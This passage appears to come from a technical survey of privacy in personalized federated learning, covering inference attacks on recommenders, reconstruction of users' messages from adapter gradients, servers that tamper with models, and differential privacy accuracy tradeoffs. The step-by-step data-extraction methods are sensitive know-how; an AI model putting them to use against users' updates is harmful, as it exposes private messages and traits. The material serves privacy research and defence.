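The protection against attacks that infer traits was weaker. In these attacks, the server sent everyone a model averaged only from women's updates, so that the updates men and women sent back would differ more. When phones shared the whole network, the server inferred gender with about 90% accuracy on MotionSense. Private layers reduced the accuracy of attacks on gender and on whether a person was overweight by 10% to 20%, but the server still inferred gender far more accurately than by guessing.

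The near-guessing result comes from a small experiment with a simple attacker. The random forest learned from about 19 people on MotionSense and was tested on about five at a time, and repeated splits reused the same 24 people. A classifier with 19 examples could easily miss a faint signal. Attacks have also improved since then. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *FedMIA* that earlier membership attacks in federated learning mostly examined the target's own updates, while their attack also uses other participants' updates.

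Some systems called "personalized federated learning" sort users into groups with similar data and train one model per group, with no private part for each user. This can expose small groups. Jung, Biswas and Palamidessi (2025), in *Mitigating Membership Inference Vulnerability in Personalized Federated Learning*, tested such a method on images of handwritten digits with 200 participants. When a minority made up 10% of participants, a membership attack was 81% accurate on the minority's model and 51.5% accurate on the majority's. With two equal groups, it was 52% accurate.

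### Clicks and traits from recommender updates

Federated recommenders keep each user's vector private by design, and attacks on them have worked better. Many of these systems learn from clicks or purchases instead of ratings. For every item the user chose, the phone adds four random items as examples of items they didn't choose. The server can see which item vectors changed, but only one in five belongs to an item the user chose.

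Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Interaction-level Membership Inference Attack Against Federated Recommender Systems*, showed how a server that follows all the rules can pick out the real ones:

1. The server labels one in five of the changed items "chosen" at random, and the rest "not chosen".
2. It invents a user vector and trains a shadow recommender on these labels, starting from the same item vectors as the phone.
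3. It compares the resulting item vectors with those the phone sent. Where they are closest, the label is probably right, so the server fixes it.
4. It relabels the remaining items at random and repeats.

The attack works because an item's label affects its vector's movement more than the private vector's starting values do. When the server knew every label but one, this comparison found the missing label for 80% to 99.9% of users, depending on the system.

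The table shows the attack's F1 score, which combines the share of its picks that are right with the share of real choices it finds. The attack picks about as many items as there are real choices, so a score of 0.67 means roughly two in three picks are right.

| Data | Average choices per user | Guessing | Neural-network recommender | Graph-based recommender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K (films) | 106 | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
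| Steam-200K (games) | 31 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Amazon (phones and accessories) | 8 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.43 |

Users with fewer choices were more exposed. The server also did better in most cases when it knew which items were popular.

Yuan and colleagues noticed that user vectors changed more during training in the graph-based recommender, which leaked less. They concluded that the more the private vector learns, the less the shared updates reveal, so they added a penalty on changes to the item vectors. On MovieLens, this cut the attack's score against the neural network from 0.59 to 0.21, while the hit rate for ten recommendations stayed at about 37%. They report that the penalty reduced the attack to guessing in all cases, but their figures are less favourable. On the Amazon data, the attack's score against the neural network never fell below 0.31. On Steam, the graph-based recommender's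 hit rate fell from 69% to 55% before the attack came close to guessing. The penalty still generally harmed recommendations less than adding noise to the updates, which the next section covers.

As a side effect, the penalty moves information about the user from the updates into the private vector, so a thief who copies that vector from the phone should learn more.

Updates to a recommender can also reveal traits. In Zhang, Yuan and Yin (2022), *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis on Federated Recommender System against Attribute Inference Attacks*, the server had the traits of 10% of users and trained a small neural network to predict traits from updates. For the other users, its F1 score was about 0.68 for gender and 0.52 for three age groups. The evidence against private user vectors is weaker than it looks from these scores, because the phones sent updates for every part of the recommender,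 including the part that takes the user's gender and age as inputs. That part leaked the most, and a design with personal layers would keep it on the phone. Updates to the item vectors and the final layers also leaked, though less. As with other MovieLens results, always guessing "man" might score about as well on gender, depending on how the F1 score averages the two groups.

### Reading messages from adapter updates

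Users can also train a language-model adapter together. Each phone keeps its messages and sends only the adapter's gradient, which is far smaller than the whole model's. Several earlier attacks fail when the attacker sees only this gradient, so adapters seemed to offer protection.

In *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) recovered the text anyway, with a server that only observes. They studied bottleneck adapters, small layers inserted into the frozen model. Each neuron in such a layer multiplies its input vector by some weights and adds a trained number, the bias. The gradient for the weights is an error signal times the input, and the gradient for the bias is the error signal alone. If the input is (3, 1, 2) and the error signal is 0.5, the phone sends (1.5, 0.5, 1) and 0.5. Dividing the weight gradient by the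 bias gradient gives back (3, 1, 2).

An adapter placed directly after the model's word vectors takes those vectors as input. The server has a copy of the frozen base model, so it can look up which word has a given vector, such as (3, 1, 2).

A batch of messages contains many words, so each neuron yields a mixture of their vectors. Suppose the batch has just two words, with vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). One neuron might give (0.7, 0.3, 0) and another (0.2, 0.8, 0). From these, the server can tell that every word in the batch has a zero in the third position, so it checks every word in the vocabulary and keeps those that do. With only three positions, some words outside the batch would also match, but few do in practice because real word vectors have hundreds or thousands of positions.

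To put the words in order, the server uses an adapter further up the model, where each input also depends on the preceding words. It builds candidate sentences, discards ungrammatical ones, runs the rest through the frozen model and checks whether the results fit that adapter's gradient.

On Qwen2.5-7B, the attack recovered essentially all the words and word pairs in batches of up to 128 sentences from linguistics examples and film reviews. On the smaller GPT2-Large, it worked for batches of 32 reviews but failed completely at 64, probably because the larger batches contained more different words than the adapter had neurons. Each neuron gives one mixture, so the server can identify at most as many different words as there are neurons.

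Chen and colleagues' main experiments favoured the attack by using large adapters, with half as many neurons as a word vector has numbers, or 640 neurons for GPT2-Large. Adapters usually have 1 to 64 neurons, according to Sami, Sen and colleagues (2025) in *Gradient Inversion Attacks on Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*. With 64 neurons, an observing server could identify at most 64 different words per update, which is still enough for a short email. The attack also needs an adapter right after the word vectors, and Chen and colleagues say that it would not apply directly to other kinds of add-on, such as LoRA. However, the gradient of LoRA's A matrix also consists of mixtures of inputs, at most r of them independent, where r is LoRA's rank.

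Making the update smaller gives limited protection because text takes up so little space. Twenty words from a vocabulary of 50,000 come to about 312 bits, or about ten 32-bit numbers, while the gradient of even a small adapter has tens of thousands of numbers. When the phones sent only the largest 10% of the gradient's entries, the attack still recovered 60% to 65% of the text.

### Servers that tamper with the model

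In the attacks by Yuan, Zhang and Chen and their colleagues, the server runs the training as promised and analyzes what it receives. A dishonest server can also change what it sends to users' devices so that their replies reveal more.

Sami and colleagues did this with an image model that cuts each picture into patches and turns every patch into a vector. Before training, the server alters the supposedly ordinary pretrained model so that its frozen layers pass these vectors on almost unchanged. It also sets the adapter's weights so that, as far as possible, each neuron responds to a different patch. Dividing the gradients then gives single patches instead of mixtures. Because an adapter has few neurons, the server uses the adapters in several layers and can repeat the attack over several rounds to collect more patches. The attack recovered large batches of small photographs with high fidelity,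 and a smaller adapter only made it take longer.

*MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Guler, 2026) extended the method to LoRA for both text and images. Earlier attacks on LoRA could work only if the batch had fewer tokens than the adapter's rank, but a tampering server avoids that limit. Recommenders have a similar weakness, since the server often controls the item descriptions as well as the model. In *RAIFLE* (2025), the server manipulates the features of the items it shows to users, which makes the users' choices easier to reconstruct from the updates.

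A phone could avoid an altered base model by downloading a well-known open model from an independent source, or by checking that the copy it received matches the original. But it would still have to accept the shared adapter's values from the server in every round, and it has no simple way to check whether someone chose them to extract data.

All the attacks on adapters need a gradient, so they don't work on a private adapter whose training never leaves the phone. But many designs, including that of Sui and colleagues, pair a private adapter with a shared one for the task. If the phone helps to train the shared adapter on the same messages, the server can attack the messages through that adapter instead.

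### Hiding one update among many

The server needs only the total of the updates, so a system can try to hide the individual ones. In secure aggregation, users add random numbers that cancel out in the total. Suppose Anna's update is 3, Ben's is 4, and their phones share the secret number 50. Anna's phone adds 50 and sends 53, while Ben's subtracts 50 and sends −46. Neither number reveals an update by itself, but their sum is 7, the correct total. *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Federated Matrix Factorization* (2022) applies this to recommenders. Users mask their gradients for every item, and the server obtains only the new item vectors, which it sends back to everyone.

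This prevents the calculation with (−2, 1) and (4, −2) if many people rated those films in the same round. If only one person rated a film, the total for that film is that person's update, so the server learns the direction of their vector, but not who they are. A dishonest server can also fill a round with its own accounts and one real user, then subtract its accounts' updates from the total to get the user's update. Even when the aggregation works as intended, the total goes into the shared model, which can leak its training data.

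Chai and colleagues use encryption instead. Phones send encrypted gradients, which the server can add up without decrypting them. However, all users hold the same secret key, so the scheme protects them only if none of them helps the server. A server that opened an account for itself could get the key and decrypt everybody's updates.

### Training that sends nothing

A phone could also skip the shared training. *PRISP* (Park, Kim and Moon, 2026) describes a system for people with little data and a small device. A hypernetwork produces a starting adapter from a written description of the task, such as tagging films, without seeing any user's data. The system then places a small square matrix C between the two thin matrices, so that the change to the model is BCA instead of BA. C starts as the identity matrix, which initially leaves the adapter unchanged. The phone keeps A frozen and trains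 B and C in one pass over ten items from its owner's history.

On LaMP, a set of six personalization tasks, the system averaged 0.378 with a 0.6-billion-parameter model. A private adapter trained for each user in the usual way scored 0.355 with the same ten items of history.

Park and colleagues describe the result as "eliminating privacy risks" and "privacy issue-free by design". They argue this from the design and do not test it by attacking the adapters. Two competing methods build a new user's adapter from those of similar users, and all the competing methods train on task data that LaMP takes from other people's histories. PRISP uses neither other users' adapters nor this task data, so nothing about other users can reach Anna through her adapter. If her phone does all the training, the server also receives no gradient to attack. These advantages hold only for the version with little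 data, because in a second experiment with full data, Park and colleagues also train the starting adapter on the task data, which includes other people's records.

Keeping the adapter on the phone also doesn't protect Anna if someone else obtains it. The phone may be stolen or infected, or it may copy the adapter to a cloud backup. A thief who can read the phone's files can probably read her messages too, and would have little use for the adapter. The adapter is a greater risk when it is copied without the messages, as in a backup of app settings, or when it remains after Anna deletes them. Training for a single pass over ten items should limit how much the adapter memorizes, though each item makes up a tenth of the training data.

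The model's answers also leave the phone, so people who receive emails it writes for Anna have limited black-box access to it. A small model on a phone may not be good enough for everything she wants to do. If she uses her adapter with a larger model on the provider's servers, the phone has to upload the adapter, and the provider then holds the parameters that local training had kept from it.

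## Can differential privacy protect users from one another without making the model impersonal?

A phone that trains its adapter alone reveals nothing to other users, but its adapter doesn't benefit from their data. FiLM vectors, task adapters and hypernetworks work well because they draw on many people's data, but this also lets one person's data affect what another person sees. Differential privacy (DP) limits that effect.

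### What the guarantee promises

DP is a property of a training procedure that uses some randomness, usually added noise. Take a collection of users' data that includes Anna's, and another that is identical except that a stranger's data replaces all of Anna's. The procedure M satisfies user-level DP with strength ε (epsilon) and δ (delta) if, for every set B of possible results,

P[M(collection with Anna) is in B] ≤ e^ε × P[M(collection with the stranger) is in B] + δ

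The same must hold with the two collections swapped. Developers choose a tiny δ, such as 0.00001, so the protection depends mostly on ε. At ε = 1, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with Anna's data as with the stranger's. If an attacker thought there was a 1% chance that Anna's data was used, seeing the result can raise that estimate to at most 2.7%.

Whether differential privacy protects a whole user or a single rating matters as much as the value of ε. Chien, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Private Alternating Least Squares*, point out that one person's ratings are correlated and can together identify them, so protecting each rating separately is much weaker than protecting the user. Liu, Wang and Smola (2015), in *Fast Differentially Private Matrix Factorization*, discuss a recommender with an ε of 250 per user. This is effectively no guarantee, since it lets one user's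 data change the probability of an output by a factor of e^250, a number with 109 digits. But they allow at most 200 ratings per user, and by their accounting the ε for a single rating is 200 times smaller, or 1.25, which looks respectable. They also argue that a typical user's ε is about 25 times smaller than the worst case, which includes spammers who rate every film contrary to the model's predictions. Even then, the typical user's ε is 10, which allows a factor of about 22,000.

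### Why ordinary DP rules out personalization

Suppose the result includes Anna's parameters, such as her user vector, and that training on her data produces parameters that suit her 90% of the time. Let B be the set of results in which her parameters suit her. By the inequality, ignoring δ, training on a stranger's data in place of hers must then produce parameters that suit Anna at least 0.9 ÷ e^ε of the time, which is 33% at ε = 1 and 81% at ε = 0.1.

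The inequality also applies to failures, which gives a stricter limit when ε is small. Parameters trained on Anna's data fail to suit her 10% of the time, so at ε = 1 those trained on a stranger's data can fail at most 0.1 × 2.7 = 27% of the time and must suit her at least 73% of the time.

| ε | A stranger's data must suit Anna at least (from successes) | The same limit from failures | An attacker's 1% suspicion can rise to |
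|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81% | 89% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 33% | 73% | 2.7% |
| 8 | 0.03% | No limit | 97% |

If a stranger's data must give Anna suitable parameters 73% of the time, even though the stranger may love the horror films she hates, the system can't be using her own data for much. At ε = 8, the parameters can be personal, but an attacker can go from a faint suspicion about her data to near certainty. *Differentially Private Matrix Completion Revisited* (2017) describes the same problem for recommenders, where ordinary user-level DP prevents a user's predicted ratings from depending strongly on that user's own preferences.

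### Joint DP and the billboard model

The conflict disappears if Anna's own parameters don't count as part of the result. Anna already knows her ratings, so a vector that reveals them to her does no harm. Joint DP, which Michael Kearns and colleagues introduced in 2014 for problems in game theory, applies the same inequality to the outputs that everyone except Anna receives. Her data may affect her own output without limit, but it can have only a small effect on all the other outputs taken together.

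Liu and colleagues give the example of a couple who use the same service for recommending places to visit. Because their location histories are similar, the service may recommend to one a place that only the other has visited, and that person may have wanted to keep the visit private. Under joint DP, the recommendation would have been almost as likely without the visit, so it is only weak evidence that the visit happened.

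Most algorithms achieve joint DP with the billboard model. A server computes a shared component, such as the film vectors, from everyone's data using a procedure that satisfies ordinary user-level DP. It publishes this component to all users, as if on a billboard. Each user then uses it and their own data to fit their personal parameters without added noise, and keeps those parameters secret.

To see why this gives joint DP, consider what happens to another user, Ben, if a stranger's data replaces Anna's:

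1. Ben's model depends only on the billboard and on Ben's own data.
2. Ben's data stays the same, so the change can reach his model only through the billboard.
3. The billboard satisfies DP, so the probability of any set of billboards changes by a factor of at most e^ε, plus δ.
4. Whatever Ben computes from the billboard therefore can't reveal more about Anna than the billboard itself does.

The argument holds equally well if Ben and all the other users pool their data and models, so it covers an attacker who opens a thousand accounts.

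The guarantee doesn't protect Anna from anyone who sees her own parameters. Bietti, Wei and colleagues note in *Personalization Improves Privacy-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Federated Learning* (2022) that it holds only as long as the user does not reveal their own model. It therefore doesn't protect her from a thief who copies her adapter, a provider that stores it or a colleague who receives an email written with it. Protecting her from them requires adding noise to her own parameters, which is a separate problem.

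The billboard model also assumes that the server can be trusted with the data or the updates it combines. Aliakbarpour, Bairaktari and colleagues (2024) note in *Privacy in Metalearning and Multitask Learning* that cryptographic protocols can typically replace this trusted server by letting users compute the result jointly without showing their data to anyone.

### Noise in the film vectors

Chien and colleagues applied the billboard model to matrix factorization. They started from alternating least squares, a standard way to train these recommenders. It alternates between calculating the best vector for each user with the film vectors fixed and calculating the best vector for each film with the user vectors fixed. Only the film step combines different people's data, so only that step needs noise.

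If vectors had just one number, and leaving aside the penalty on large numbers, the film step would be a division:

film's number = sum of (rating × user's number) ÷ sum of (user's number)²

Both sums run over the people who rated the film. Chien and colleagues cap the length of each user's vector and the number of films each user can contribute to, which limits how much one person can change the sums. They add random noise to both sums in proportion to that limit. They compute each user's vector from the noisy film vectors and that user's exact ratings.

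The noise distorts the numbers of rarely rated films most. Suppose everyone's number is 1, everyone rates a film 4, and the noise adds 20 to the upper sum and subtracts 20 from the lower one. With 10,000 ratings, the film's number is 40,020 ÷ 9,980 = 4.01, which is almost exactly right. With 40 ratings, it is 180 ÷ 20 = 9, which is useless. The system can't use less noise for the rarely rated film, because that would expose the few people who rated it.

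This matters because ratings are uneven. In MovieLens-10M, a set of 10 million film ratings, the most popular 20% of films have more than 85% of the ratings. Chien and colleagues learn vectors only for the more popular films and predict the user's average rating for the rest. Among the films that get vectors, they have each user contribute ratings of the least popular ones. *Multi-Task Differential Privacy Under Distribution Skew* (2023) instead divides each user's privacy budget unevenly across films, which visibly improves predictions for films with few ratings and has little effect on popular ones.

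On the 400 most popular films in MovieLens-10M, Chien and colleagues' method needed only 23% of the users to match the error of the best earlier private method. With all users, its error was at least 7% lower. It lost relatively little accuracy compared with training without privacy, especially at an ε of 10 or more, but the privacy guarantee means little at that level.

### Private FedRep, step by step

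A system can compute each film's vector instead of learning it separately. It describes each film by d features, such as genre, length and actors, and learns a shared matrix U that converts these features into a vector of k numbers. The prediction is the dot product of this vector and the user's vector v. U has d × k numbers, while each user's vector has only k.

Snedeker, Zhou and Bassily (2025), in *Private Model Personalization Revisited*, describe an algorithm called Private FedRep that learns U from n users, each with m examples. Each user sets aside half of their examples for the end. The training then repeats these steps for T rounds:

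1. The server sends the current U to every user.
2. Each user's device draws two separate batches from the first half of the examples. It uses one batch to find the v that gives the smallest squared error with the current U.
3. The device uses the other batch to calculate the gradient for U, and sends it to the server.
4. The server clips each gradient. If its length is over a limit ψ, the server scales it down to ψ. With a limit of 2, for example, it would multiply a gradient of length 10 by 0.2.
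5. The server averages the clipped gradients, adds random noise to each of the d × k numbers and uses the result to update U.
6. The server adjusts U so that its columns have length 1 and are at right angles to one another.

After the last round, the server publishes U. Each user fits a final v to the examples they set aside, and never shares it.

Clipping means that one user can move the average by at most 2ψ/n. The noise has a standard deviation of

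C × ψ × √(T × log(1/δ)) ÷ (n × ε)

where C is a constant. Doubling the number of users halves the noise, while four times as many rounds need twice as much. Step 6 stops the noise from making later gradients larger, and using separate batches also keeps the gradients small. Both allow a lower clipping limit and therefore less noise.

In this algorithm the server receives each user's gradient before clipping and noise. Every row of the gradient is a multiple of the private vector v, so the gradient exposes v as the film updates described earlier do. Private FedRep therefore protects users from one another but not from the server, unless something like secure aggregation hides the individual gradients.

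Snedeker and colleagues prove a limit on the excess risk, which is how much larger the average squared error on new data is than with the best possible U and user vectors. In simplified form, leaving out constants and logarithms, the limit is:

d²k/(n²ε²σ⁴) + d/(nmσ⁴) + k/m

Here σ measures how varied the users are. If nearly everyone's vector points the same way, the data contains little information about the other directions, σ is small, and the limit is large.

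| Term | Source of the error | With 200 users | With 20,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| d²k/(n²ε²σ⁴) | Noise added to U | 0.125 | 0.0000125 |
| d/(nmσ⁴) | Learning U from limited data | 0.025 | 0.00025 |
| k/m | Fitting each v to one user's examples | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The last two columns use d = 50, k = 2 and m = 10, the sizes in Snedeker and colleagues' experiment on synthetic data, with ε and σ set to 1. The hidden constants could be large, so the figures only show how the terms change. The error from privacy falls by a factor of 10,000 with 100 times as many users. Collecting more examples per user doesn't reduce it, because DP hides a user's whole contribution, however large. The k/m error doesn't come from privacy, since each user would have it even with a perfect U.

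An algorithm that Prateek Jain and colleagues published in 2021 has a privacy term of d³k²/(n²ε²σ⁴), which is dk times the new algorithm's, or 100 times in this example. Since the term falls with the square of n, the new algorithm needs a tenth as many users for the same limit. The comparison holds when users vary about equally in all k directions. It is between upper limits on error, so the algorithms' actual errors may differ less.

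The proof requires every user's best parameters to be exactly U times some v. It also assumes that the features are uncorrelated and equally variable and the loss is the squared error. A language-model adapter meets none of these conditions. *Sample-Efficient Personalization* (Pal, Varshney et al., 2022) relaxes the requirement that users fit a shared U by also giving each user a few private corrections to individual parameters, for tastes that the shared matrix can't express. A version of the method satisfies DP in the billboard model.

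Someone who joins after training can download U and fit their own v without sending any data to the server, so their privacy with respect to other users is perfect. Snedeker and colleagues prove nearly the same limit for such a newcomer, provided the newcomer's tastes fit the same U.

### How much protection to ask for

Joint DP doesn't require a billboard. The server could instead send each person a separate, private result. Aliakbarpour and colleagues compared four goals of increasing difficulty:

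- **1-out-of-t DP** protects Anna from an attacker who sees the result of one other person among the t users.
- **Joint DP** protects her from an attacker who sees everyone else's results.
- **A DP billboard** protects her from anyone who sees the published component, and the users who contributed must get good personal models from it.
- **DP metalearning** also publishes a component, but it must work for new people who did not contribute.

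To show the gaps between these goals, they use a simple problem. Imagine that t people each answer the same d yes-or-no questions about their health, and each wants to know the average answer to one question. Which question they choose is also private. The table gives the squared error of the estimates, leaving out constants and logarithms, with yes counted as 1 and no as −1:

| Goal | Error | With 1,000 people, 100,000 questions and ε = 1 |
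|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 1/t | 0.001 |
| 1-out-of-t DP | 1/(ε²t²) + 1/t | 0.001 |
| Joint DP | 1/(ε²t) + 1/t | 0.002 |
| DP billboard or DP metalearning | d/(ε²t²) + 1/t | 0.101 |

The more averages an attacker can see, the more noise each one needs. A server that answers people separately gives out at most 1,000 averages. A billboard can't reveal which questions people chose, so it has to cover all 100,000. Aliakbarpour and colleagues prove that no billboard algorithm can achieve substantially lower error than the table shows, and they find a similar gap for a classification problem.

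1-out-of-t DP reduces accuracy very little here, but it is a poor choice for a service that anyone can join, because an attacker with a thousand accounts would see a thousand results. Joint DP is much safer and still far more accurate than a billboard in this example. Most algorithms that satisfy joint DP use a billboard, so some of them may be adding more noise than necessary. However, the accuracy gap depends on having far more questions than people, so a service with millions of users and a small shared component might gain little from separate results.

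Unlike separate results, a billboard also works for newcomers. Under DP, replacing one contributor's data with a newcomer's barely changes the billboard, so a billboard that suits the contributors must suit similar newcomers almost as well. If the contributors' average error is α, on a scale from 0 to 1, the newcomers' error is at most e^ε × α + δ. An error of 0.05 can grow to about 0.055 at ε = 0.1, or 0.14 at ε = 1. By the same reasoning, Anna's parameters in the conflict described earlier would have to suit strangers. Here that is an advantage, because the shared component is supposed to suit everyone.

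### What privacy costs in accuracy

Personalization can reduce the accuracy lost to differential privacy, because the noise affects only the shared parameters and the personal parameters can make up for some of the damage. Bietti and colleagues tested this with models that add a shared set of parameters to a personal one. A setting, α, controls how fast the shared parameters learn compared with the personal ones. At α = 0, each user trains alone and privacy doesn't reduce accuracy, while at very large α, everyone uses the same model.

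They first predicted tags for questions on the programming site Stack Overflow, using data from 500 users with about 300 to 500 training documents each. Without privacy noise, an intermediate α of 10 gave the best results. With noise, models that relied heavily on the shared part quickly got worse, and a small α worked best at reasonable levels of privacy.

The results were less favourable for recognizing handwritten digits from 1,000 people with about 100 training images each. Training alone generally did poorly, probably because digits look much the same whoever writes them. A small but nonzero α still helped when the privacy guarantee was strong. With a neural network whose lower layers were shared, training alone did very poorly because those layers kept their random starting values.

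Bietti and colleagues also estimate how many examples each user needs before training alone works better. In the simplest case, where everyone needs the same parameters, this number grows with the square of the number of users and the square of ε, so halving ε cuts it to a quarter. Users whose needs differ should reach that point with fewer examples, since the shared model suits them less.

*Learning across Data Owners with Joint Differential Privacy* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) compared the options directly. The experiment divided 10,000 images of handwritten digits among a varying number of owners, each with at most eight of the ten digits. Under joint DP, each owner trained one of the network's final layers privately and shared the rest. Under full DP, all owners shared the whole network. Both methods used ε = 1.

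| Owners | Images per owner | Training alone | Joint DP | Full DP | Sharing without DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,500 | 94.5% | 46.6% | 44.4% | 96.0% |
| 64 | 156 | 92.1% | 76.5% | 69.8% | 94.0% |
| 128 | 78 | 86.4% | 81.7% | 80.8% | 93.8% |
| 256 | 39 | 76.8% | 78.4% | 74.0% | 92.0% |
| 512 | 20 | 72.4% | 74.2% | 60.2% | 93.3% |

Joint DP was more accurate than full DP in every row, but it beat training alone only with 256 or more owners, and then by less than two percentage points. With 512 owners, the joint DP results varied by about eight points between runs, so its lead there could be chance. On a harder set of clothing images, joint DP led training alone by 4.2 points with 256 owners and 3.1 points with 512. Sharing without privacy protection was 11 to 19 points better than joint DP at these sizes, so joint DP lost most of the benefit of sharing.

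The guarantee in these tests also protects users less than the name "differential privacy" suggests, because it covers only a single image. With 39 images per owner, an ε of 1 for one image becomes an ε of about 39 for the owner by the standard calculation. A personal model needs to protect all of a person's data, which would take much more noise at the same ε. On the other hand, a commercial recommender has far more users than the 512 owners in these tests, and privacy reduces accuracy less as the number of users grows.

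Accuracy also depends on which parameters stay private. In another test on the digits, Huang and colleagues got 74.0% accuracy when the owners shared everything and 78.4% when each kept one of the final layers private. When each owner kept the network's first two layers private, accuracy fell to 18.6%, because the shared layers received differently processed images from each owner and could not learn anything useful for all of them.

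Where to add noise also matters for language-model adapters. *SDFLoRA* (2026), which covers adapters that many users train together, warns that adding the same noise to every parameter can significantly reduce accuracy, particularly in large models and when users' data differs. It suggests that selective noise could preserve more accuracy. In the billboard model, that would mean adding noise to the shared adapter but not to each user's private adapter, provided that the private adapter never leaves its owner's control.

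## Can noise protect a user's records from someone who holds the user's parameters?

Joint DP leaves Anna's own parameters unprotected, and user-level DP would make them impersonal. Record-level DP adds noise to her parameters but gives a weaker guarantee than user-level DP. It requires that training on all of Anna's data and training on the same data minus one record, such as a message or a rating, produce nearly the same distribution of parameters. Her parameters can then show that she dislikes horror films, but not whether she gave one particular film a 1.

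The fewer records a user has, the more noise it takes to hide one of them. In the film recommender with a penalty, a second rating moved one user's vector from (1.60, 0) to (1.52, −0.61). Hiding that rating takes noise of about 0.6 or more, which would ruin a vector only about 1.6 long. When a user has a hundred ratings, each one moves the vector much less, so much less noise can hide it.

### Clipping and noise in each training step

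The standard way to train adapters and soft prompts with this guarantee is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD, which Martín Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016. Each training step has four parts:

1. The system computes a separate gradient for each of the n records in the batch.
2. It shortens any gradient that is longer than a limit C, the clipping norm, to length C.
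3. It averages the gradients.
4. It adds random noise with a standard deviation of σC/n to every coordinate of the average, and updates the parameters with the result. Here σ is a setting called the noise multiplier.

One record can add at most C/n to the average, and the noise is σ times that amount. Private FedRep does the same with each user's gradient instead of each record's.

Take a clipping norm of 1, a noise multiplier of 1 and batches that contain every record. For a user with 100 records, the noise in each coordinate is 0.01. For a population with 100,000 records, it is 0.00001. The total length of the noise also grows with the square root of the number of parameters:

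| Per-user parameters | Number of parameters | Length of the noise, 100 records | Length of the noise, 100,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small user code | 8 | 0.03 | 0.00003 |
| Recommender's user vector | 100 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Soft prompt | 81,920 | 2.9 | 0.003 |
| Private adapter | 4.19 million | 20 | 0.02 |

The averaged gradient has a length of at most 1, so the noise in one person's adapter is at least 20 times as long as the signal. In an eight-number code, the noise can be as little as a thirtieth as long as the signal. Noise therefore obscures much less of the signal when the per-user parameters are small. The code of Sui and colleagues would be a natural candidate, but its starting value and the 256 history features would also need noise because they come from the user's history.

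The example covers a single step and does not give its ε, which is about 4.4 at a δ of 0.00001. That is already a weak guarantee. To keep the same ε over 100 steps, the system needs ten times as much noise in each step. The signal can then add up to 100 times that of one step. The noise, which partly cancels between steps, also adds up to 100 times as much, so the ratio stays at 20 to 1.

For a given batch size, a larger dataset also lowers the sampling rate, which is the chance that a given record is in a batch. *Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates the total privacy loss from this rate, the noise multiplier and the number of steps. With 67,000 records and random batches of 1,024, a record is in only 1.5% of the batches, so each step reveals much less about it. Someone with 100 messages can't have both large batches and a low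 sampling rate. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) notes that DP fine-tuning generally needs large datasets and large batches.

The noise also does less damage than its length suggests. In the gradient's direction, the noise is 0.01, while the signal is up to 1. The rest of the noise pushes the adapter in millions of other directions, many of which hardly affect its predictions. This is why DP training of large models can work, and why measuring the lost accuracy takes experiments.

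### Accuracy with DP prompts and adapters

The number of parameters affects accuracy but usually not ε. A theorem in *DP-SAPF* (2026) shows that with the same clipping norm, noise multiplier, sampling rate and number of steps, DP-SGD gives the same guarantee for LoRA as for training the whole model. But according to *LoRA and Privacy* (2026), projecting the training onto a few dimensions can sometimes hide information by itself and lower ε.

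Duan, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023), in *Flocks of Stochastic Parrots*, compared DP soft prompts with other methods on the language model RoBERTa. They also tested a prefix, which adds trained vectors at every layer instead of only at the input. The four tasks are judging whether a film review is positive (SST-2), a sentence answers a question (QNLI), two questions mean the same (QQP), and one sentence follows from another (MNLI). The table shows accuracy at ε = 8, with the percentage-point drop from non-private training in brackets.

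| Trained part | Parameters | SST-2 | QNLI | QQP | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt | Under 10,000 | 92.3% (3.3) | 84.1% (5.4) | 81.5% (5.0) | 75.2% (7.3) |
| Prefix | Under 100,000 | 92.0% (4.4) | 87.2% (7.7) | 82.6% (8.8) | 80.6% (9.8) |
| LoRA | 1.2 million | 93.0% (3.6) | 88.6% (6.1) | 86.3% (5.9) | 82.9% (7.3) |
| Whole model | 125 million | 85.9% (10.5) | 84.8% (9.9) | 86.2% (6.1) | 83.3% (6.9) |

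Noise generally reduced the accuracy of soft prompts the least, but they were less accurate without it. LoRA was best on three tasks and nearly best on the fourth, although it has over a hundred times as many parameters as a soft prompt. With this much data, the noise is small enough that a method's ability to learn the task matters more than its size. *Privacy Enhanced PEFT* (2026) found a clearer benefit from small size. On Enron emails and another text collection, a compact adapter with 65,600 parameters predicted text better than LoRA at every privacy level.

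Soft prompts on a larger model lost more accuracy. When Wang and colleagues trained them on Llama-2-7B at ε = 8, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 90.6% on film reviews, from 72.0% to 62.4% on tweets, from 93.5% to 83.7% on news and from 92.4% to 86.0% on a collection of opinions. On a smaller model, training at the same ε reduced an already weak membership attack to nearly random guessing.

Wang and colleagues also propose a way to use a DP prompt with a model that is too large for the user's device. The provider compresses its model to two layers. The user trains a soft prompt on this small model with DP-SGD and sends the provider only the prompt, which the provider then adapts to the large model using public text. The prompt satisfies DP before it leaves the user's device, so nothing the provider does with it can weaken the guarantee. At ε = 8, the transferred prompts reached 89.9%, 59.6%, 82.6%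 and 80.2% on the four collections, compared with 90.0%, 61.2%, 86.7% and 87.4% without noise.

Predicting text is closer to what a personal adapter does than sorting it into classes, and there noise can do more harm. *JUMP* (2026) trained large LoRA adapters on scientific papers:

| ε | Perplexity on new text (lower is better) | AUC of the best membership attack |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 4.66 | 0.675 |
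| 20 | 7.05 | 0.520 |
| 10 | 7.89 | 0.514 |
| 1 | 18.67 | 0.502 |

The weakest setting, ε = 20, stopped the attack almost as well as the strictest one and did far less harm to the model. However, DP guarantees almost nothing at ε = 20. Ignoring δ, it limits the AUC of any membership attack to e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 0.73 at ε = 1 and over 0.999 at ε = 8. The protection observed at ε = 20 therefore depends on the attacker having no better method.

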